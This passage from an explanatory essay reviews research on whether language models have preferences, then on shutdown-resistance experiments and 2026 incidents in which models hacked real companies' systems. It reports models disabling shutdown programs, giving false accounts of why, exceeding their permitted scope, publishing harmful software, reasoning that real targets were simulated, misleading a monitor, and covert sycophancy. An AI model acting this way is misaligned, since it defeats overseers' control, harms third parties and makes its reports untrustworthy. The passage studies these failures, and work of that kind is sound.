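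Other signs of consistency also grew with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured by a model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices better. They also valued a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked questions with free-text answers, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

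That last result is important because a ranking from one kind of question helped predict answers to another. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". But the free-text answers are still hypothetical choices, with nothing at stake for the model.

### What the models seemed to value

In the fitted preferences, more capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by physical force, which is reassuring. Less reassuringly, larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, and most models had similar left-leaning political preferences.

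The most widely discussed finding concerned human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

"Utility Engineering" then calculates how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Using the same method, it reports that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christians for one atheist and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

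These ratios are easy to misread because they don't show how strong the model's preferences are. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, ten American lives equal one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. With variances of 0.5, the model would save one Japanese person rather than one American about 99% of the time. If a is only 0.1 and b is 0.23 higher for Japan, the exchange rate is still ten to one, but with the same variances the model would choose the Japanese person only 59% of the time. In this second case, the model only slightly favors Japan and barely responds to the number of lives.

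### Always answering "A"

Even the strongest models sometimes chose the same letter when the options were swapped. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. This could mean that it had no preference and was responding only to the layout of the question.

Mazeika and colleagues think that GPT-4o is indifferent between the money and the car when it answers "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered the sum to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. Always answering "A" would then be how it responds when it has to pick between options it values about equally. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

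The money example is persuasive because the letter stops mattering once one option is clearly better. But the model may not be using "A" to express indifference. A small, fixed bias towards the first option would also decide the answer only when the options are close. Averaging is sensible in either case.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities depended on wording. They translated and rephrased the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The translations covered six other languages. The rankings from GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini were highly correlated across these versions. This is good evidence that the answers don't depend on the incidental details of one prompt. But every version made the model choose one of the two outcomes.

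### The chance to stay neutral

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on two answer scales. The first had four points and no midpoint, so the model had to favour one country's people, and it again ranked some countries above others. The second added a fifth option, "No preference", which GPT-4o chose for every pair, so all 11 countries had the same score.

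Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers are largely constructed in response to the format of the question. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they did not repeat the exchange-rate calculation. They did reproduce the unequal treatment of countries, but it disappeared when they added one option.

Format also had large effects in their other experiments. On questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of the full answer often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results considerably, particularly for letters that stressed the long or the short term.

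Neutral answers are common in other models too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends. When asked about their preferences in general terms, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. They varied more in concrete scenarios. Some Llama models mostly picked a side, while versions of Mistral 3 8B stayed neutral in nearly all scenarios, which left too few choices to build a ranking.

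Neutrality may just be the polite answer. Developers train chatbots not to rank nationalities, and *Utility Engineering* notes that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked outright. A person with a prejudice might also tick "No preference" on a form. That would explain Khan and colleagues' result even if the model does rank nationalities, but it also makes the ranking harder to test, since the model's denial no longer counts as evidence against it. We would need to know whether the forced choices predict anything the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

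### Making an option better

A set of numbers that fits 500 fixed outcomes may not predict how a model would respond to a slightly different outcome. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making outcomes from *Utility Engineering* gradually better or worse. It arranged seven versions of an outcome in a "ladder", with the original in the middle. A ladder about religious freedom, for example, might run from a right to pray at home to a right to worship openly anywhere.

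Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of 100 ladders of improving outcomes with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers some outcome to a new library, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the library. They therefore counted the cases in which a model chose the ladder outcome at least as often at each step as at the one before. This happened in 59.5% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1%, when it could reason before answering.

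The models understood the ladders. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. A model could therefore prefer step five to step four, yet choose step four over the library more often than it chose step five over the library.

The measure is strict, since a single changed answer among the 20 at one step can make a whole ladder fail. By a looser measure, the choices mostly followed the ladders upwards. But Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer each time, so random variation can't easily explain so many reversals. The ladders help predict what a model will choose, but their fine ordering is unreliable. Reversals were more common for religion and personal freedom than for the protection of life and species.

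Ajayi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size. Among three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the medium-sized one was the most consistent, and reasoning first helped all three:

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Ladders with no reversal, answering at once | Ladders with no reversal, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

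This doesn't directly contradict the finding that cycles become rarer as models get larger, because a model can rank a fixed list of outcomes without cycles and still respond erratically when someone edits one of them. Developers also often train small models to imitate larger ones, so a model's size is a poor guide to how it became consistent. But a low rate of cycles isn't enough to support the claim that larger models have more coherent *values*.

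### Offering a model what it says it wants

If a person says they would love to see a charity funded, we expect them to try harder when their work could fund it. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) looked for this effect in seven language models. They first repeated the forced choices, using religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to fit them, so by this measure the models had very consistent preferences.

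The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promises.

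The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Zhou and Ackerman then changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse work, and that the judges would notice:

| First version of the prompt | Second version | First version's win rate |
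|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged the model to do well | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Called the model "world-class" | Called it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning would fund something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The models evidently could improve when urged to, so they had not been doing their best. They also took the promised consequence into account, since they did worse work when it was harmful. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes, which did not come from each model's own ranking.

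Zhou and Ackerman report that offering a preferred outcome was no better than offering none. Similar stakes would not explain this result, even though the low-ranked prize also saved lives in three of the four sets of outcomes, and a decent person would work hard to save people of any nationality. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although the harmful sponsors affected them. The experiment still gives us good reason not to treat a forced-choice ranking as a list of things a model will work for.

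Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the kind of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task would lead to a donation, how long models persisted with it depended on who would receive the money.

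Economists often estimate how much someone cares about others from a few simple questions, then use the estimate to predict that person's behaviour in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether this works for language models. Judging by their answers to the simple questions, every model cared a great deal about the environment. Their choices in strategic games implied much less concern for the environment and less concern for their partner's payoff, so predictions based on the questions would have overestimated the models' generosity.

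### Choosing a task and then doing it

Some experiments that compare what models say with what they do involve no real action. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asked models about general principles and then about concrete situations. For example, it asked whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then told the model that it controlled a runaway trolley. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that the second question is as hypothetical as the first. In their own experiments, models had to do the tasks they chose.

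Anthropic had already run tests of this kind and published the results in its *system cards*, the long reports on a model's abilities and risks that it releases with its major models. According to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report which tasks the models choose, and how far those choices depend on how helpful, harmless, difficult and urgent a task is and how much agency it gives the model. The tests cover only these five features, and because they include only one company's models, we cannot tell from them whether a preference is unique to Claude.

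Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers. In the first experiment, a model chose between a short version of a task and a long version with twice as many items, then did the one it chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. For the same amount of text, models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

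In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to choose questions that involved explaining concepts or fixing problems, and to avoid those that called for ethical judgements or product recommendations. They also preferred questions they could answer very helpfully, and avoided those with a high risk of harm. These two preferences held across models from different companies, so the similar preferences in Anthropic's reports are probably not unique to Claude. Models also strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because a model can avoid disappointing the user by not answering the question.

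The favourite category was what the researchers called leisure. They had let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to invent questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every kind that people had actually asked. In the third experiment, models chose between professional tasks and began work on them. They tended to favour scientific and technical work and avoid real estate.

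The researchers consider many of these preferences *emergent*, meaning that the training objectives do not easily explain them. Developers want a model that will sort long lists, so if we knew only that a model's objective was to be helpful, we would not predict that it picks the short list. Attributing a preference to the model therefore adds information. But some of the results have more ordinary explanations. A list of 160 Roman numerals offers more chances to make a mistake than a list of 80, whereas a metaphor can't be marked wrong. A model trained to be accurate might avoid the longer list for that reason. We could test this with a task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word many times.

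The leisure result has a similar problem. A language model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the others on the website Quora. Since the models also preferred well-written questions, they may have chosen the leisure questions partly because they were better written. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues acknowledge that features they did not label could have caused the preferences. They also had no access to the models from before developers trained them to be assistants, so they could not tell at which stage the preferences arose.

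It is debatable whether a model loses anything by choosing a long task. People dislike tedious work partly because it takes time they could spend elsewhere, but a model that finishes early gains no free time. It loses something only if something about the work matters to it, which is part of what we are trying to find out. The experiments do show that the choice has a consequence and predicts which work a user will get.

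The consistency results also depended somewhat on which models the researchers included. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. When the researchers left out models with a strong bias towards the first or second option, this trend weakened, and a similar trend for professional tasks was no longer statistically significant. The researchers prefer to include those models because choices that depend on position are inconsistent whatever the cause. That is fair for judging how far to rely on a model's choices, but less so for judging whether a biased model has orderly underlying preferences.

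### Looking inside for a desire

Philosophers disagree about what would make such patterns desires. Simon Goldstein and several co-authors have argued for looking inside the model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise three conditions that Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini set for an internal state to be a desire. The state must be about something that could be true or false, such as the user getting a correct answer, and it must have effects. It must also work roughly as people ordinarily think desires do, by disposing the system to act in ways that would bring about what it desires if its beliefs were true.

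Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein give a practical reason for this approach. We have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Researchers can pause a model and read or rewrite the state of every neuron, which nobody can do with a person.

*Utility Engineering* provides some of the evidence they would want. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations while it read a description of that outcome. The probes worked better in larger models, where their predictions came close to the utilities fitted from the models' answers. So the models contain information about which outcomes they will choose. But we would expect the same of any system that answers consistently, including one that has only learned what a pleasant assistant would say.

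Another experiment bears on whether the information has effects. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. When it answered in free text, it still named its highest-ranked option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before. This suggests that its free-text answers and the answers used to rank its options draw on something in common. But retraining can change many things in a model at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate a state that functions as a desire.

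Zhou and Ackerman's result is the bigger problem. If a state disposes a model to bring about an outcome, it should have some effect on the model's work when good work would produce that outcome. The states that predict forced choices had no such effect in the tasks Zhou and Ackerman tested. By Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own third condition, then, whatever the probes find looks more like a disposition to give certain answers than a desire.

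### Why probes may be too coarse

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes could settle the matter even with better data. Their first worry is that researchers find the concepts they look for, because several concepts may fit the same labels. A probe for truth, for instance, might actually detect what experts widely believe. Similarly, a probe for what a model wants might detect what an assistant is supposed to say it wants.

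They also argue that mental states can differ in ways that show up only across situations. Philosophers distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer can accept during a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. We could tell the two apart by changing what is at stake and seeing whether the lawyer still treats the client as innocent. A probe trained on true and false sentences would probably give the same reading for belief and acceptance.

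Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying behaviour in many settings. They borrow an argument from neuroscience that nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. People have to notice that birds fly and how they use their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute. They propose varying a language model's training, standing instructions, prompts and available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They accept work on a model's internals but think it should follow hypotheses that come from behaviour.

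The experiments mostly support them. Researchers learned about the limits of forced-choice rankings by adding a neutral option, improving an outcome or giving the model work to do, without looking at activations. The results also show that which settings are tested matters more than how many. Mazeika and colleagues tried many languages, labels and contexts, and the rankings barely changed, but the rankings stopped predicting behaviour when the model had an essay to write. Access to tools also makes a difference. When Wang, Lobanova and colleagues let models write about anything, 84% of the essays were contemplative, and memory and attention were popular subjects. With a web browser and a place to run code, the same models chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

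But studying behaviour first doesn't tell us which behaviour to believe when it conflicts. GPT-4o ranks nationalities when forced to choose, but declines to rank them when it is allowed to. Asking more questions of either kind would only confirm that it does both. The coin-collecting agent presented the same problem, because its behaviour fitted several goals. Evidence from inside the model could help. Suppose researchers found an internal state that drives the forced ranking. If changing that state also changed how the model divided food aid between countries, the neutral answers would look like politeness. If it changed only the forced answers, the neutral ones would look sincere.

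The two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. Goldstein also co-wrote *AI Revealed Preferences*, which uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

### Taking ordinary talk at its word

A third group of philosophers asks for less evidence at the outset. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) treat people's readiness to describe chatbots as knowing and wanting things as a reasonable default that evidence can overturn. They argue that if years of letters had convinced us that a pen-pal had a mind, it would be arbitrary to change our view only because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. They apply this reasoning to mental states that do not require much, such as beliefs and desires, and urge more caution about conscious experience.

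They also answer the common objection that models fail when someone changes a task slightly. A model that fails this way may have memorised answers, like a student who does well only on one teacher's arithmetic tests, but failures can have other causes. Language models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than as individual letters, which shows little about whether they can count. People make predictable errors too, and we don't conclude that they can't understand questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer without noticing that it was Noah's ark.

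This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that order effects alone prove a model has no preferences, since people's choices also depend on how the options are presented. It helps less with Zhou and Ackerman's result. To excuse that failure, we would need something that stopped the models from acting on their preferences, as the chunks stop them from seeing letters. The other conditions in the experiment count against the two obvious explanations, that the models could not write any better or that they ignored the prize. On the default view, we should therefore stop claiming that a model wants the outcomes it ranks highly, at least in any sense that implies it will work for them.

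The claim that a model would rather not answer obscene questions is much better supported. The models only had to choose a question and then answer it, and this preference was one of the strongest that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found. Attributing it to a model lets us predict which of two new questions the model will choose, which is more than Dennett could do by attributing to a lectern a desire to stay put. Before treating the preference as a quirk, an auditor would also want to reword the questions and change something inside the model, as with planted behaviours. The models' dislike of real estate would need the same checks, since it could come from another feature those tasks share.

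The way we ordinarily judge people's preferences does not clearly settle whether GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. If a colleague insisted that all lives were equal but named a country when forced to choose, we would not immediately call them prejudiced. We would want to see whom they helped when they could. We could get similar evidence about an AI agent by observing how it distributes a real aid budget when it has no reason to think that anyone is studying its values.

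## Models that resisted shutdown: a drive to survive or an unclear instruction

A language model that picks a kayak over a parrot never has to act on that choice. In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI agents, reported that some models interfered with a program that was about to switch off the computer they were using, which looked more like acting on a preference.

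In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems undone, or alter or disable the shutdown program and carry on. OpenAI's o3, the company's most capable model at the time, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

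Nobody had told o3 to accept the shutdown in those runs, so Schlatter and colleagues added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the program in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without it.

We can explain o3's first 79 acts of sabotage by their outcome. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, and o3 could provide them by keeping the computer running. The later runs are harder to explain this way, because the user had asked for two things and the model could not do both.

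### What the models said about it

OpenAI did not let users see its models' chain of thought, so Schlatter and colleagues asked the models afterwards what they had done and why. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. Others claimed they had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when they had been told to do the opposite. Some quoted the real instruction correctly and then reported that they had disobeyed it.

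One excuse the models often gave for ignoring the user's request to allow shutdown was that the developer's instructions ranked higher. OpenAI does train its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. But when Schlatter and colleagues moved the request into the developer's message, the models sabotaged the shutdown more often, so they probably made up the excuse afterwards.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind test their own company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning they can read. In a similar environment, the model requests one maths problem at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a message that the next request will shut the model down. If it obeys and requests the next problem, it can never submit its answers.

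Gemini made the next request immediately in only 7% of 1,000 episodes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted every other response as non-compliance, so the other 93% did not necessarily involve sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, as a conscientious employee might.

Gemini complied in 84% of episodes when warned in advance that a shutdown message might come and that it must obey it. In the rest, it sometimes tried to rename or disable the shutdown program, and it always wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to finish the task, or at least not lose its progress. In 89% of these episodes, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

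Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told Gemini that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown, so they also told it to keep requesting problems. It now complied in all 1,000 episodes. It complied again in all 1,000 episodes in which it read that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes with the same instructions.

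In a final experiment, Rajamanoharan and Nanda restored the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%, so the models may resist very occasionally. The researchers also accept that resistance could return in a modified environment.

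### Where clearer instructions were not enough

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade had meanwhile tried four clearer instructions of their own, with less success. Each told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and the most emphatic added that this should take priority over "literally any other instruction". The models resisted less often, but OpenAI's still often disabled the program. Codex-mini, a programming model, prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests despite being told to allow it.

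Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found that those prompts worked less well than the ones they had written. They concluded that the models are extremely sensitive to the wording of an instruction, and that this environment is too noisy to reveal any mild preference for survival the models might have.

A reader of Palisade's post suggested why emphasis might fail. Developers train reasoning models on many tasks that a program grades automatically, and the reader suspected that the models act as if every task will be graded this way. The reader therefore wrote a prompt saying that the model would earn points for doing the user's task but, once notified of a shutdown, could earn points only by letting it happen. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini avoided it once.

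The reader had also clarified other things that confused the models, such as how to submit answers, and had refined the prompt by testing it on two of the three models. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the points. Codex-mini in particular had kept inspecting files as if it had a programming job to do, and the shutdown program was the only interesting code there.

### Three explanations and their predictions

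These experiments test three explanations. The model may favour its own survival. It may have a strong pull towards finishing whatever task it is on, even against an instruction that it understands. Or it may be willing to follow the most important instruction but misjudge which one that is. All three predict sabotage in Palisade's original set-up, just as two goals fitted the coin-collecting agent's training levels, but they come apart when someone changes the set-up:

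| Change | Self-preservation | Finishing the task | Misread priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies | Three models always complied |
| Prompt ranks shutdown above the task | Still resists | Resists less | Complies | Full compliance with one wording, some resistance with others |
| Prompt says the shutdown is permanent | Resists more | No change | No change | More resistance with the basic instruction, almost none with clearer ones |
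| Developer gives the instruction instead of the user | No change | No change | Resists less | More resistance |
| Prompt gives points for shutting down | Still resists | Complies | Complies | At most 1 run in 100 resisted |

The first change is the most informative about whether the models wanted to survive. A model that wanted to keep running would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the last problem as before it, but none of the three models resisted after it.

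The third row contains the best evidence for a drive to survive. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", every model they tested resisted more. But the models may well have recognised this as fiction and played the part of an AI trying to survive, a role that would have been common in their training data. The warning also had almost no effect once the instructions were clear. Gemini complied when it expected to be wiped, and with the reader's points prompt, adding the warning produced at most 2 cases of resistance in 100.

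The reader went a little too far in taking this to rule out a survival instinct in these models. The reader reasoned that an instinct that gives way whenever the current task requires it is hardly an instinct, but people who very much want to live sometimes obey orders that put them in danger. Still, assuming the models have a preference that clear instructions reliably override would add little to our predictions in this environment.

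The results distinguish less clearly between the other two explanations, misread priority and a pull towards finishing the task. Misread priority accounts for Gemini's behaviour, because its reasoning shows difficulty reconciling two orders and it complied once they no longer conflicted. It explains codex-mini's behaviour poorly, because that model's instructions stated which order came first, and it wrongly predicts what happens when the developer gives the instruction. A pull towards finishing the task fits those cases better. Palisade never claimed that a survival drive was the cause, and its researchers agree with Nanda that something like a drive to complete tasks is a substantial cause of the behaviour.

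### Does it matter if the model only wants to finish?

Writers on AI risk have long argued that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. On this argument, a model that disables a shutdown program to finish some maths problems is a small example of what they feared.

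In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one critic objected that the models do see that staying on is useful, and that for now they simply care more about explicit instructions. Developers can tell a model not to prevent its own shutdown, but they cannot list every other unwelcome step that might help with a task. A defender of the post replied that a model may see that shutdown would stop it from doing a particular task, or training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the first explanation fits the experiments without the second. The critic answered that the general tendency is just the same reasoning applied to more tasks.

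They disagree about what a model would do when it has no unfinished work. So far the evidence favours the defender, since the models shut down without resisting after they submitted their answers. This would be less reassuring for an agent that runs a project for months, because it would nearly always have unfinished work.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda class the behaviour as an accident risk, in which an unclear instruction leads to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this does not show that future systems will resist when the result would be a catastrophe. It adds that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

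### The incidents of 2026

In the shutdown experiments, the models could harm only a test environment. In 2026, Anthropic had to explain why several of its models had broken into real companies' computer systems. The models had been doing hacking exercises where the goal was to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

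Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that the real targets they attacked were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, added two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

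Anthropic's researchers tested the explanations by rerunning recorded incidents from a chosen moment, after changing what the model had just read. If a model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, better evidence that the target was real should have stopped it.

Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of these incidents, had published harmful software where outsiders could install it, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Stronger evidence that the surroundings were real, given when it was about to commit to this plan, mostly didn't change what it did. The evidence raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often, about 45% of the time. It always abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even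 then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, with no task to finish, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement after only about one in every 100 actions. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It calls the second fault *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

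Mythos 5 seems to have kept going partly out of momentum. It stopped in 90% of runs when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems were in bounds, but in only 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier. Like the models in the shutdown experiments, it could follow a clear instruction, but the instruction soon had less influence than the model's own activity.

The other models misunderstood different things. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, whose name closely resembled its fictional target's, but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator cut it to zero. So a mistaken belief about permission explains much of the model's behaviour,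 although it had barely considered whether it had permission. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it always admitted that nobody had.

An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a complete replica. The model stopped its attack after recognising a real company. This may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that moment. But when the researchers gave it a way to end the exercise without penalty, it used that option in every replay from the point where its original target had gone offline. In a fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a faulty command prevented it.

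The models' behaviour looks like a tendency to finish the task, combined in each case with a belief that made it easier to carry on. The same tendency explains most of the shutdown results. None of the behaviour suggests a wish to survive, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

### How sure Anthropic is

Anthropic is more confident about what the models did than about what they believed. Its researchers most trust the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions, because those are the sources they have the most experience with, though the written reasoning had misled them in July. The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% of those it thought no operator would read. Tools that translate activations into text gave some hints that it had unspoken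 doubts about the simulation, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive on their own.

The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs. When Anthropic ran the program on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as having no real stakes. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

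Anthropic did not find a single cause in training either. It had prepared some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure, but it left them out when training the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. In a later experiment, it trained another copy with a wider range of such tasks. That copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. The result also fits the guess that training had taught Palisade's models to finish tasks and seldom to stop.

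Many training tasks also take place on imitation websites, so the models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used this assumption to excuse bad behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes, where the websites were in fact fake.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added some cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged these much less severe and found minimal real-world impact.

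### The same model in another laboratory

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July, in which the model's internet access was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model tried to get harmful code into software maintained by someone unconnected to the test. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

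Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in a simulation. The model again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A sincere belief that the targets were simulated can't explain those attacks. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

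Re-creations like this are flawed because a model that calls the situation fake is correct. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. In every severely harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating these runs as important evidence of a fault, rather than as harmless play, because a model's claim that it is in a simulation is a poor guide to what it would do to real people.

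## AlphaZero's chess concepts: what grandmasters could learn

People could read Mythos 5's written reasoning, although it misled them. AlphaGo writes no reasoning, so people have to explain its moves from its search and its network. The search is easy to show because it consists of lines of play. The network estimates how promising a position is based on a huge number of past games, and nobody can trace that estimate back to particular ones. One writer in an online discussion about transparent reasoning concluded that people could see part of AlphaGo's reasoning but would miss the most important part.

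The writer added that programmers could easily have AlphaGo show a few lines of play that support the network's evaluation. These might persuade a viewer, who would still not know why the network rated the position highly. If someone then refuted one of the lines, the evaluation would hardly change, because it never depended on that line. Insisting on explanations also has a drawback, since a Go master who played only the moves they could justify would play worse.

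One way to test whether people have learned the idea behind a line of play is to see whether they find good moves in new positions, since someone who only found the line persuasive could still repeat it. Researchers at DeepMind tried this with chess grandmasters, using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Like KataGo, it combines search with a learned evaluation.

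### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its network might have had nothing in common with how people think about chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to look for human concepts in the network. They defined each concept as a small program that takes a position and returns a number. One returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while others score how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move. Many came from the chess engine Stockfish 8, and the researchers wrote 116 more.

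For each concept, they used tens of thousands of positions from human games to train a probe to predict the concept's number from the activations in one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Such a simple program can't compute much about chess by itself, so if it predicts well on new positions, the network has probably already computed most of the concept. McGrath and colleagues also tried the probes on the board position alone and on an untrained network, where the probes usually did much worse.

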